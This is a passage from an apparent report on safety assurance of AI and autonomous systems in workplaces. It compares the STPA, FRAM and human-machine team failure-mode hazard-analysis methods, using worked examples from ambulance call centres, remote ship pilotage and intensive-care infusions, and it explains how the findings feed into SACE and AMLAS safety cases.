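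Neither account lists the requirements or recommendations, except for the demand about Welsh in the protocol. ASSIST is therefore more useful as an example of how to apply a work-system model than of the findings it produces. The ambulance service had not started using the software when the University of York described the project's effect there. Nigel Rees, who led the Welsh side, valued the project mainly as preparation for future AI. Three of the protocol's seven authors worked for Corti. This gave the team access to the development process, but it also gave some members an interest in the outcome. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (2023), Sujan has since used the project to argue that designers should take a systems approach from the start.

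### Drawing the interactions

An interactions diagram could help explain the Danish result. The diagram below is an invented example for a Welsh call centre, but the points about language and the operator's role come from the protocol.

```
                         Few recordings in Welsh
                                    |
                                    1
                                    v
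Caller ----------- 2 ---------> Software
 |   ^                              |
 3   6                              4
 v   |                              |
Operator <--------------------------+
 ^
 5
 |
Rule about finishing the set questions
```

1. The developer has little Welsh speech to train on, so the software is more likely to miss an arrest when the caller speaks Welsh.
2. The software receives only what the phone picks up.
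3. The operator listens to the same caller, but can also ask a question and notice a hesitation.
4. The software flags a possible arrest. After several false alarms that week, the operator may not act on it at once.
5. Managers check whether operators have asked all the set questions. An operator who wants to act on the flag has to break off and explain why later.
6. The operator tells the caller how to press on the patient's chest. The caller puts the phone down to do it, which leaves the software with less to go on.

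Arrows 4 and 5 together could produce what the Danish trial found. The software would recognise the arrest early, but the operator would finish the questions first and reach the same conclusion herself a little later. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Copenhagen, but the diagram shows an analyst what to look for, such as the delay between a flag and the operator's next action. It also suggests that changing the rule about questions might save more time than improving the software.

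The sixth arrow leads back to the second, a connection that a list of barriers would not show. A diagram can become too crowded to be useful if the analyst draws everything. The anaesthesia team coloured its arrows to separate the anaesthetist's interactions from the patient's. The analyst can also draw a separate diagram for each scenario and leave out whatever plays no part in it.

### Mapping pilotage before it moves ashore

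Maritime pilots still board nearly every ship they guide. Bouyssou Chen (2026), in *Remote Pilotage*, explains that they climb a rope and wood ladder between two moving vessels, and that on average two die at work each year. Guiding ships from land would remove that danger. It would also change the pilot's relationship with the people on the bridge, and the job depends on that relationship.

In November 2024 the International Maritime Pilots' Association launched an international study of remote pilotage. The first phase analyses remote pilotage as a socio-technical system, and the second assesses the technology, which is not yet advanced enough for trials. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy is working on the first phase. *Mapping safe maritime pilotage* (Preston, 2026) describes how this work began with an "as is" model of how pilotage works today.

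The researchers first used a work-system model to sort the official documents. They were not confident that the result fully represented the work, so they talked to pilots and visited a maritime school in Warsash, England, where pilots train. Some of the team tried a scaled-down ship there. They are still going back to pilots to correct the model.

The conversations with pilots have already added to what the documents cover. According to the documents, radar and electronic charts help the pilot direct the ship. Pilots pointed out that the type and layout of this equipment vary from ship to ship, so they have to learn an unfamiliar bridge each time they board. Both the documents and the conversations highlighted the exchange of information between the pilot and the ship's master. This exchange begins with a briefing and continues throughout the passage. Its quality depends on factors such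 as where the pilot boards, how the bridge team divides its work, and whether everyone speaks the same language well.

An analyst can now ask what would happen to each of these if the pilot stayed ashore. An unfamiliar bridge might matter less if every ship sent its data to the same screens. The exchange with the master would probably suffer. One of the ten accident investigators Bouyssou Chen interviewed said a remote pilot would lose the lookouts who call out a concern as soon as they see it. The investigators came from eight countries and answered a single open question, so their replies identify possible problems but do not measure them.

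Bouyssou Chen also consulted two experts on automated mining, where operators already control trucks and excavators from a distance. One claimed that smell is the only sense machines cannot yet replace. The other said that a machine can stop automatically if its operator stops responding. Neither point transfers easily to a ship. A truck that stops in a quarry is usually safe, but a loaded ship in a narrow channel keeps moving with the wind and the current. A map of the present work helps an assurer notice such differences before borrowing a solution from another industry.

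The few existing exceptions to ordinary pilotage show how much local conditions matter. Portuguese law addresses the danger of the boarding ladder by allowing remote pilotage if the weather is too bad for the pilot to board and the master agrees. On the Gironde estuary in France, pilots may guide ships by radar from land only in good weather, a rule that seems to address the danger of guiding a ship they cannot see properly.

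The pilots' association knows the work better than anyone, but its members' jobs will change if remote pilotage succeeds. Companies that sell the equipment, by contrast, have an interest in its success. One investigator suspected that remote pilotage served economic interests more than pilots' safety, while another thought it might relieve Japan's shortage of pilots, many of whom are elderly. York can make its model more credible by publishing it in enough detail for people on both sides to challenge it.

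### Trying out work that does not exist yet

A description of current work can suggest what a new technology will disturb, but finding out how people will respond to it requires showing them at least an imitation.

A stakeholder panel is the simplest way to begin. The analyst invites people from different parts of the people map, describes a plausible future shift and asks what they would need. Panels are good at exposing conflicts, such as when a manager expects the software to reduce staffing and the staff expect it to give them more time. However, they provide poor evidence about behaviour, because participants cannot reliably predict, for example, whether they would notice an alert within ten seconds while a caller was screaming.

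ASSIST's plan was to evaluate the software in simulation, away from live calls, and record how long it took to recognise a cardiac arrest and to act, along with users' experience and how hard they felt they were working. Simulation puts no patients at risk and lets researchers repeat a rare event as often as they like. But a simulator reproduces only what its designers thought to include. If they leave out the rule about finishing the set questions, operators may respond to alerts faster than they would at work.

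Both the software and a realistic simulator can be expensive, and a design team may want to know whether an idea is any good before paying for either. A Wizard of Oz prototype, with a hidden person in place of the machine, is a cheaper way to find out, and York's air traffic control project, WIZARD, used one. A session might go like this:

1. The researchers write rules for what the imaginary software can detect, what it will advise and how quickly.
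2. A controller handles simulated traffic on a screen that displays the advice.
3. In another room, the "wizard" watches the same traffic and sends advice according to the rules, including some wrong advice that the researchers have planned.
4. The researchers record what the controller accepts, rejects or fails to notice, and how long it takes.
5. Afterwards they tell the controller about the wizard and discuss what happened.
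6. They change the rules and run the session again.

Changing a rule takes minutes instead of the months it could take to change real software. According to the project's own description, its approach makes prototyping cheaper and requires less time and fewer resources. That seems likely for early designs, although the description in the review by Preston and colleagues includes no figures.

The method's main weakness is that people imitate machines badly. A wizard who used to be a controller understands the traffic and may quietly correct bad advice, so the simulated software looks more sensible than the real software will be. Machine-learned software can also fail in ways no experienced person would think of. Strict rules and planned mistakes help, but the results are evidence of how controllers respond to a certain kind of advice, not of how often the finished product will give it.

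### Cost and the analyst's judgement

These methods probably take less staff time than many developers fear. The 14 people in Seoul each gave between 60 and 80 minutes, or 14 to 19 hours in total. Fifty-three hours of observation is about a week and a half of one person's work. The analysis takes much longer, because researchers have to type up the notes, sort them and discuss the categories. Getting permission can also be slow. Researchers who want to observe hospital staff may need a formal agreement, background checks, vaccination records and the approval of an ethics board. The Health Research Authority's *ASSIST* gives the study's planned length as a little over 11 months.

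A developer who changes the product every few weeks cannot wait for a new description of the work system each time. But most of the description is about the ward or the call centre, which changes more slowly than the software. A hospital could keep one good description and update it for each new product. It would then pay for a full description only once, and suppliers would not have to guess how the ward works.

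The results also depend on who does the analysis. The observer in New England was a mechanical engineer, well placed to notice tangled cables and weak wireless signals. A nurse might have paid less attention to these and more to a colleague's tone of voice. The team tried to compensate by including nursing researchers in the analysis, and three investigators coded the notes independently before agreeing on the results. This process reduces the effect of individual quirks in interpreting the notes, but it cannot recover what the observer did not write down.

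If two analysts with different backgrounds mapped the same ward independently, comparing their maps would show how much the description depends on the analyst. Hardly anyone does this, presumably because it doubles the cost. A cheaper version is for each analyst to observe a single shift. If one map includes an important interaction that the other lacks, neither map is ready for a safety case.

The hardest problem in describing the work system is that the work to be assured does not exist yet. Staff adapt to new technology in ways they cannot foresee, and the technology often changes before it is introduced. In remote pilotage, for example, nobody yet knows which sensors a pilot would have. A good description therefore separates what people do now from what the analyst expects them to do later, and states those expectations precisely enough to be proved wrong. A manager can check the prediction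 "Operators will act on an alert within 15 seconds, including at night" during the first month of use, whereas "The software will support operators" is too vague to check.

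## Methods for finding hazardous interactions

An observer on a hospital ward may note that nurses copy information from the computer onto paper. This is useful, but to find a hazard, an analyst must also name a harm, work out which conditions could together cause it, and look for a change that would prevent it. Suppose a delivery robot takes its instructions from the computer record. A doctor stops one of a patient's medicines. The nurse writes this on her sheet but goes on her break before updating the record, so the robot brings the medicine to a colleague, who gives it to the patient. A good description of the ward might include all these facts under different headings without connecting them.

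STPA, FRAM and a newer method for teams of people and machines offer different ways to make such connections. Their developers wanted to find hazards that arise even when nothing breaks.

### Starting from failures

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what could fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components of a system, asks how each could fail and works out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

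Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that such methods assume that each component works independently and behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole system, that there are no feedback loops, and that the analyst can examine interactions in pairs. These assumptions were close enough to the truth for many electromechanical machines, but they often don't hold for software and people.

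In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When car ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the car would have considered what happens if the device fails, but this trouble arose while the devices and the ferries were all working properly.

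In another example, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator at an Austrian university, although aircraft with the same pedals didn't have this problem. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without this feedback that they had stopped, the pilots braked harder and for longer. Correcting the software would remove the cause of the damage, which stronger pedals would not do.

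According to slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, a system can be unreliable without being unsafe, and vice versa. A broken coffee machine on a ship's bridge is unreliable but not unsafe. The ferries were an example of the reverse, because their passengers would have been in some danger if they had needed to get off quickly.

This criticism of the older methods comes largely from people who promote an alternative, and it is a little harsh. A careful analyst could include "operator believes the ship is already turning" in a fault tree, but she would have to think of it herself, because working from a list of components would not lead her to it.

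### The four steps of STPA

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or software, acts on something, receives feedback and forms a model of its state. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates this with a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, so the software treated the craft as landed and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

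The analysis has four steps: define its purpose, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. In a hypothetical example, software navigates a ship while an operator ashore supervises that ship and two others and can take over the steering.

**Defining the purpose** means choosing the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. For the ship, these might be:

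- Loss: somebody is killed or injured, or a vessel is damaged.
- Hazard: the ship does not keep a safe distance from another vessel.
- Constraint: the ship must keep a safe distance from other vessels. If it does not, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision.

In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe the system as a whole at this stage and to list no more than about seven to ten hazards. "Camera failure" would not qualify because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts with the camera may never consider the operator.

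The handbook recommends drawing the boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. Fishing boats would be outside it, and the analyst would assume the worst about them, for example that they carry no transmitter and do not give way.

**The control structure** is a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down it, and feedback runs up.

```
        Manager of the shore centre
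          |                   ^
   staffing, rules     reports, complaints
          v                   |
             Operator ashore
          |                   ^
   take over, confirm,   alerts, video,
   steer, hand back      planned course
          v                   |
           Navigation software
          |                   ^
   rudder and engine     radar, cameras,
   commands              position
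          v                   |
       The ship, among other vessels
```

Analysts identify **unsafe control actions** by asking how each command could be dangerous. STPA has four standard ways, shown here for the operator's command to take over the steering.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator does not take over although the ship is heading for a fishing boat |
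| Given when it causes a hazard | She takes over during a correct avoiding turn and cancels it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | She takes over when there is no longer room to turn |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She hands back control before the ship is clear |

The same command can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances, so a test that only checks whether the takeover button works would cover very little of the table.

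**Loss scenarios** explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a safe command might have no effect. In the late takeover example, an alert sounds when the fishing boat is one nautical mile away and the two vessels are closing at 15 knots, so they will meet in 240 seconds. The ship takes 90 seconds to turn clear after receiving a command, which leaves the operator 150 seconds. She needs 60 seconds to finish dealing with another ship, 40 to understand the situation and 10 to take over and order the turn. This adds up to 110 seconds, so she has 40 to spare.

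But the screen shows the course the software has planned, which already curves around the fishing boat. She takes this for the ship's actual course and waits a minute to watch it turn. The software has not begun the turn, because its designers made it wait for her to confirm the plan. Her command now comes 20 seconds too late, even though every component has met its specification.

The analyst can turn the unsafe control action around and require the operator to take over in time. By itself, this requirement only tells her not to make the mistake. The scenario suggests requirements that would make the mistake less likely or easier to recover from:

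1. The screen must show the ship's actual heading and clearly mark any planned turn that has not begun.
2. If the operator has not confirmed the plan or taken over within 30 seconds of an alert, the system must alert a second operator who is free to act.

The second operator would have 240 − 30 − 90 = 120 seconds and would need about 50. A tester can check both requirements, and an assurer can trace them back to the loss when adding them to the safety case. But the second requirement also creates a new controller. If both operators send commands at once, the ship could receive contradictory orders, so the analyst has to go back to the control structure.

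The fourth step depends most on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. A reviewer can easily see whether a table covers all four kinds of unsafe control action, but it is much harder to tell whether the analyst has thought of every reason for a late takeover.

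### STPA and human error on remotely controlled ships

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, think STPA needs supplementing to analyse the human causes of unsafe commands, so they combined it with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). HFACS sorts the human causes of accidents into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences.

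With the help of five experts, they analysed a ship with a small crew that people can also control remotely. They identified 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by the operator and 14 by the ship's systems, and 42 factors that could cause them. Their fullest example is an operator who sends a command to avoid a collision too late. They trace it through the four levels:

1. The unsafe act is a delayed decision.
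2. Too much information and a cluttered screen have weakened the operator's situation awareness.
3. Supervisors have provided too little simulator training and have not monitored the workload.
4. The organisation has put throughput ahead of the design of the control centre and the management of fatigue.

This keeps the analyst from stopping at "the operator was slow". A better screen might help at the second level, but not if the organisation responds by giving each operator another ship. The chain is an illustration, not a record of a real delay.

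The full results are less detailed than the example. Eight of the 24 factors listed for operators came from HFACS. Six of these are preconditions, such as limited situation awareness, and the other two are inadequate supervision and unclear division of tasks. An assurer would need much more detail about those two before asking a shipping company to change anything.

Whether STPA needed the addition of HFACS is also debatable. Leveson and Thomas hold that STPA already covers people, organisations and safety culture, and regard HFACS as one of the older methods that explain accidents as chains of failures. Zhang and colleagues' control structure stops at the remote operations centre and leaves out the managers who staff it and the company that sets its budget. If they had included these as controllers, STPA might have led them to some of the same causes. The classification is still a helpful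 prompt for analysts who tend to leave managers out of the diagram.

The analysis also departs from the handbook in places. It lists collisions among its hazards, though they are closer to losses. At least eight of its 27 unsafe control actions concern information that a person or system fails to receive, receives late or misreads, although Zhang and colleagues explain that feedback is not a control action. These dangers are real, but counting them as unsafe control actions makes the total hard to compare with another team's.

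The operator's location matters more. In some passages she receives orders from the control centre, which suggests that she is on board, while others describe operators who are ashore. An operator on board can look out of the window when the screen is confusing, but one ashore has only the screen. The same late command would therefore need different scenarios and requirements in each case. Zhang and colleagues do not derive detailed requirements for either. They recommend backup systems, better prioritised alarms and more training, and acknowledge that the method gives no probabilities.

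### FRAM and everyday variation

In STPA, the analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe, while in FRAM the analyst starts with ordinary work and studies how it varies. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, introduced FRAM in 2004 as a model of accidents and later broadened it into a method for studying work that goes well too. FRAM is based on the idea that success and failure come from the same source. People adjust to interruptions and shortages, usually with good results, but several adjustments can occasionally combine badly, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

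An analyst using FRAM generally works as follows:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. List the functions, which are the things people and machines do, and describe each one under six aspects.
3. Find out how the result of each function varies, for example by coming late or being incomplete.
4. Choose a situation and trace how the variations affect one another.
5. Decide which variations to reduce and which to support.

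The six aspects are what connect the functions. The output of one function can become any of the other five aspects of another. In intensive care, the function "give the drug" might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | A written prescription or a doctor's spoken order |
| Output | What the function produces | The patient has received the drug |
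| Precondition | What must be in place beforehand | A usable line into a vein |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A nurse, a pump and the drug |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The prescribed dose and the pump's limits |
| Time | How timing affects the function | Another drug is due on the same line at two o'clock |

A team that included Mark Sujan studied infusions in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. As Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, the unit was interested in how automated and autonomous technology might help. The team, whose clinicians had backgrounds in nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia, held roughly monthly meetings and workshops between September 2018 and May 2019, walked through the process twice and built a model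 with 38 functions.

The work varied most when staff ordered, gave and double-checked drugs. In urgent cases, doctors sometimes gave spoken orders and wrote the prescription afterwards. A patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with too few lines, so nurses had to decide which went first. They sometimes used a line whose entry point showed early signs of infection, because delaying a vital drug would have been worse. Double checks ranged from a methodical inspection to a quick confirmation. Sometimes they happened after the infusion had started, or not at all.

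Each variation had a reason. For example, the unit's rules favoured both checking a colleague's infusion and staying with one's own patient, but a nurse who stops to do the check leaves her patient. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of infusions in a veterinary hospital, cites research that found similar pressures in human medicine. Staff skipped double checks or did them superficially because of time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources.

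### How harmless variations combine

Furniss and colleagues document the variations but do not trace them to an injury. The following example is invented but uses only kinds of variation they found. In it, a small patient with a damaged liver needs intravenous paracetamol for a fever.

1. The doctor is busy putting a line into the patient's neck, so she asks for the paracetamol aloud. The patient gets it sooner.
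2. The nurse gives it straight away, because it takes only 15 minutes and the line will then be free for an antibiotic. She throws away the empty bottle.
3. She enters the volume in the electronic record and plans to sign the paper chart when the doctor has written the prescription.
4. The doctor writes the prescription 40 minutes later. By then the nurse is on her break.
5. A nurse covering for her finds an unsigned prescription and prepares the drug. A colleague quickly checks the drug, dose and patient against the chart, and everything matches.

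The patient receives a second dose within the hour, although doses should be at least four hours apart. The pump has delivered both correctly. A single extra dose may do no lasting harm, but this patient has a smaller safety margin, and the same thing could happen again the next day.

The mistake happened because the output of one function, "write the prescription", is normally the input of another, "give the drug". After a spoken order, the prescription should only complete the record, but on the chart it looks exactly like a new instruction. The other variations removed the clues that the drug had already been given. With a slower infusion, the bottle would still have been hanging by the bed. The first nurse would have remembered if she had been there, and a thorough check would have included the electronic record.

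A manager might react by banning staff from giving drugs without a written prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn against building such a rule into new technology, because in an emergency the delay could be disastrous. A milder change would be to have the doctor write "already given at 13:10" next to the prescription. Automation could also be dangerous here, because if the hospital installed software that sent every new prescription to an autonomous pump, the pump could begin the second dose before any nurse could question it.

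With 38 functions there are 8,436 possible groups of three, so the analyst has to choose which to trace. Furniss and colleagues left out ordinary errors, such as picking up the wrong drug, because they wanted to understand conflicts in the work without judging the staff. An assurer would have to add those errors. Furniss and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one unit and could have involved more people in gathering and checking the data.

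### Failure modes in teams of people and machines

STPA and FRAM can both include software that has learned from data, but neither has a standard list of the ways that software's output can mislead people. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose one in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project, and they want designers to look for these problems before building the system.

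The method represents the person and the machine as two loops of observing the situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. The loops may run at very different speeds. The analyst first draws the activity with separate lanes for the person and the machine and marks every point where information passes between them. She then applies a general list of failures to each point, adapts the list to the system, and traces the causes and effects of each failure.

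The general list comes from looking at the same exchange in two ways. One is to ask whether the person is using the output as the designer intended. She might misuse it, for example by relying on it for something it was not designed to do, or disuse it by ignoring it. The other is to ask about the machine's behaviour:

- *Accuracy*: how often is the output acceptable?
- *Bias*: is there a pattern in the unacceptable outputs?
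- *Variability*: does the same input always produce the same output?
- *Stability*: can a small change in the input change the output a lot?
- *Uncertainty*: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report how confident it is?
- *Robustness*: does performance decline gradually near the limits of the conditions it was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues explain stability using the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50 per cent and red otherwise. If the reading hovers around 50, the light keeps changing. Designers can often prevent this by making the light wait for a larger change before it switches. The Uber car in Tempe had a more serious problem of this kind when it kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

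The worked example is an imaginary airport where AI recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the controller cannot understand the AI's recommendation in time.

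Tracing the effects forwards, Larwood and colleagues find that after several such experiences the controller may either stop reading the recommendations or follow them without understanding them. Tracing backwards to the causes, they find that the situation may be at the edge of what the AI was designed for, or that small changes in the data may keep altering the recommended order. They suggest warning the controller when the situation is near that edge, training her to judge when to trust the AI, and watching for unusual patterns in which recommendations she accepts.

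The method mainly adds a link between a property of the software and a human reaction. For a controller with six aircraft waiting, a recommendation that changes every ten seconds may be worse than none, yet a developer might list this instability as a minor defect in a test report because each recommendation is reasonable on its own.

The method is at an early stage. Larwood and colleagues at the engineering firm Synoptix do not claim that their list is complete, and they want analysts to use it alongside established work on human factors and system safety. They give no fixed procedure for tracing a failure through the system, which is probably the hardest part. They also did not test whether designers who use the method find problems that others miss.

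### Comparing the methods

| | STPA | FRAM | Team failure-mode method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it treats as a hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions | It has no separate category; the danger is a harmful combination of normal variations | A failure in what passes between person and machine |
| What it needs | Losses, controllers, commands and feedback | Detailed knowledge of everyday work | A diagram of activities and knowledge of how the AI behaves |
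| What it can easily miss | Informal help between colleagues, and the good reasons for breaking a rule | Plain errors and equipment failures, if the analyst leaves them out | Staffing, surroundings and relations between people |
| Probabilities | None | None | None in the published example |

STPA and FRAM differ partly in emphasis. STPA could have found the repeated paracetamol dose, because giving a drug to a patient who has just had it is an unsafe control action, and the unsigned chart explains why the nurse believed the patient had not had it. STPA would probably have found the problem faster than FRAM. But an analyst who had only the control structure might then have recommended banning spoken orders without learning why the ward needs them.

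Similarly, an analyst using FRAM could have found the late takeover at sea if someone had noticed that operators wait to see a planned turn begin. STPA makes such a problem easier to find before there are operators to watch, because the analyst can work from the design. This is a considerable advantage for a new technology.

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA, that in every evaluation against FMEA, fault trees and similar methods, it found all the causes the others found and many more, at a lower cost. The handbook gives no figures for these comparisons and refers readers to presentations at workshops on the method. A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better, because some may be duplicates or very unlikely. The comparisons were with methods that start from failures, so they do not show how STPA compares with FRAM.

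A fair comparison would also have to measure how far analysts agree, since different analysts may list different hazards, just as they may map a ward differently. No second team repeated the analysis in either the study of remotely controlled ships or the study of the intensive care unit, so these studies provide only indirect evidence.

Even within the shipping study, the labels are inconsistent. The table lists an operator in poor physical or mental condition as a causal factor, but the discussion calls this factor "mental overload", although information overload has its own entry. The study first describes one unsafe control action as a failure to receive information about the ship, and later as a misinterpretation of combined sensor data. If one team can describe the same item in two ways, two teams would probably differ more.

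Furniss and colleagues expect FRAM analyses to differ. They compare their model with one from a Turkish study of a neonatal unit. The Turkish model has similar functions but concentrates on preparing the drugs and includes less about spoken orders and double checks. This is partly because the English unit bought many of its high-risk drugs ready-made, so preparation varied less. They also accept that analysts handle a complex system in different ways. Unless two teams analyse the same ward separately, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the analysts.

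### TIGARS and the use of both methods

TIGARS, the project on automated road vehicles, was the only one of the 22 York projects to use both STPA and FRAM.

A hypothetical automated shuttle that stops at a school illustrates what each method could contribute. With STPA, an analyst could ask when a command to pull away would be unsafe, and derive a requirement to check for children beside the doors. With FRAM, she could study how the stop works on ordinary days. She might find that parents park in the bay when it rains, so the shuttle stops further out and children step between the parked cars to reach it. Each adjustment makes sense, but the shuttle's sensors may have a poor view of the gap between the cars. The analyst can add this situation to the STPA scenarios and ask the operator to monitor how often the bay is blocked.

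Using two methods takes more time, and their results can overlap. To judge whether the second is worth the extra time, a project team could record which method first revealed each hazard and how many hours each analysis took. A short FRAM study of the busiest stop might reveal more new hazards than a second month of STPA on the whole route.

STPA and FRAM tell an analyst what to do with information about people and their surroundings, but they do not collect it for her.

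### From a description of work to a hazard analysis

Each element of the work system has a place in all three methods, though not always the same one.

| Element | In STPA | In FRAM | In the team failure-mode method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Controllers, with beliefs that may be wrong | Those who carry out functions, and resources for other functions | The human lane |
| Tasks | Control actions | Functions | The steps in each lane |
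| Tools and technology | Ways to send commands and receive feedback | Resources and controls | The other steps and the screen between the lanes |
| AI | A controller that also receives commands | One or more functions | The machine's lane |
| Organisation | Controllers higher up, such as managers | Controls, resources and time | Reasons for misuse or disuse |
| Physical environment | Disturbances, and reasons why feedback fails | Preconditions and sources of variation | Conditions near the limits of the design |
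| External environment | Regulators as controllers, and worst-case conditions | Functions in the background | Causes to trace backwards |

*A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* follows this route with FRAM. It studies people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin and move between care settings. The researchers sorted documents, observations and interviews into the categories of SEIPS 101, which also helped them identify the tasks that became the functions of a FRAM model. They then looked for variations that a hospital could monitor as early signs of trouble.

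Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026), in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, set out a similar route to STPA. The analyst breaks the work into tasks, notes conditions such as fatigue and time pressure, works out which mistakes these make more likely, and links each mistake to an unsafe control action. In their example, an operator faces many alarms during a suspected cyberattack, and security alerts look the same as ordinary ones. She misreads the pattern and responds too late. The resulting requirement is that the system must make critical security alerts look different and require operators to acknowledge them.

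The scenario is only an illustration, but the notes about conditions address a weakness in how people use STPA. A control structure doesn't show how conditions change with the time of day. If the description of the shore centre records that one operator covers the desk alone between two and five in the morning, the analyst can see that nobody would receive an alert sent to a second operator during those hours.

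The analysis can also show what is missing from the description. An analyst who draws the arrow from the ship to the operator has to write down what the operator would see if a planned turn had not begun. If she can't, she needs to go back to the shore centre and look at the screen.

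## Building the findings into a safety case

A hazard analysis gives the assurer scenarios and requirements, such as an alert that goes to a second operator if the first does not respond. To include such a requirement in a safety case, she has to state what it will achieve, explain why, and collect evidence that would have been different if she were wrong. Published guidance on autonomous systems helps her do this for the technology, but she has to work out more of it herself for findings about night rotas and closed doors.

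### AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument

AMLAS, York's guidance on machine-learned components, would cover a self-adjusting pump's software for predicting how a patient will respond to a change of dose. According to McDermid and colleagues, developers first define the component's role in the system. They then set requirements for its performance and robustness, and show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Later stages cover training, testing and installing the model.

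SACE would cover the whole pump on the ward. Two smaller methods connect SACE to AMLAS. In one, analysts look for errors in how the system perceives its surroundings, such as a misread blood pressure. In the other, they look for decisions that would be bad even if the system perceived everything correctly, such as raising the dose too fast.

In 2025, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues published the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument for the complete safety case. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* explains that the argument addresses both technical and sociotechnical safety, and that it builds on AMLAS, SACE and York's work on ethics assurance. McDermid and colleagues describe the ethical principles as benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness, with transparency added because machine learning is hard to inspect. A hospital could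 use these principles to ask whether the patients who bear the pump's risks are also the ones who gain from it. The Foundation funds the centre, so its description of the argument as "world-first" is not independent.

The BIG argument allows claims about the work system. An assurer would turn to SACE for the detailed steps, but SACE covers only some of the human side.

### Where people enter SACE

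*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), sets out eight stages. At the end of each, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own claims and evidence. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw a safety argument as a diagram. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. One branch below it covers the operating context the developers designed the system for, and another covers what happens if the system leaves that context.

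| Stage | What the team does | Where people and organisation enter | What an assurer may have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | The division of responsibility between people and the machine | Staffing, shifts and workload as conditions of use |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Combines a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the system | Doctors, nurses and patients with whom a pump interacts | What the staff believe and decide |
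| 3. Safe operating concept | Sets requirements and limits for safe behaviour | A pump's alarms must not distract nurses unnecessarily | Requirements that the hospital has to meet |
| 4. Safety requirements | Passes the requirements down to subsystems and components | No specific place | Who is responsible for training and rotas |
| 5. Design | Shows that the design can meet the requirements | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who know the ward |
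| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for deviations and ways to deal with them | No specific place | How staff would react to each failure |
| 7. Outside the operating context | Plans a safe response, which may be a handover | Handover time, monitoring, skill, overriding and authority | Evidence from the staff who would take over |
| 8. Verification | Tests, simulates or mathematically proves that the system meets its requirements | The suitability of the people who run the tests | Trials with working staff |

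The advice on handover covers people in the most detail. Hawkins and colleagues note that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. They warn that an operator who does not understand what a system is doing may override it when it is right, and that people can be unsure who is in control when authority is unclear. These concerns also apply inside the operating context, where a nurse may have to question what a pump is doing while it is still working.

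The stage on hazardous scenarios has a more basic limitation. The team lists the decisions the system could make, then compares the real state of the world with the system's belief about it. In one of the guidance's examples, a patient's blood sugar rises, and an insulin pump registers the rise but keeps the infusion the same. The team would record this as hazardous because the decision is wrong.

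When the patient on the self-adjusting pump bleeds, the pump correctly registers the falling pressure and raises the dose as designed. A team that looked only at the pump's belief and decision could easily record the outcome as safe, although the steady reading hides the bleeding from the nurse. Adding a column for the nurse's belief exposes the problem.

| Patient | Pump's belief | Pump's decision | Nurse's belief | Outcome |
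|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Pressure is falling | Raise the dose | The patient suddenly needs more of the drug | She looks for the cause |
| Bleeding | Pressure is falling | Raise the dose | The patient is stable | The bleeding continues |
| Bleeding | Pressure is steady, because of a sensor fault | Keep the dose | The patient is stable | Nobody notices the bleeding or the low pressure |

The first two rows differ only in what the nurse believes. The extra column is not part of SACE, but a team could add it without changing the rest of the process.

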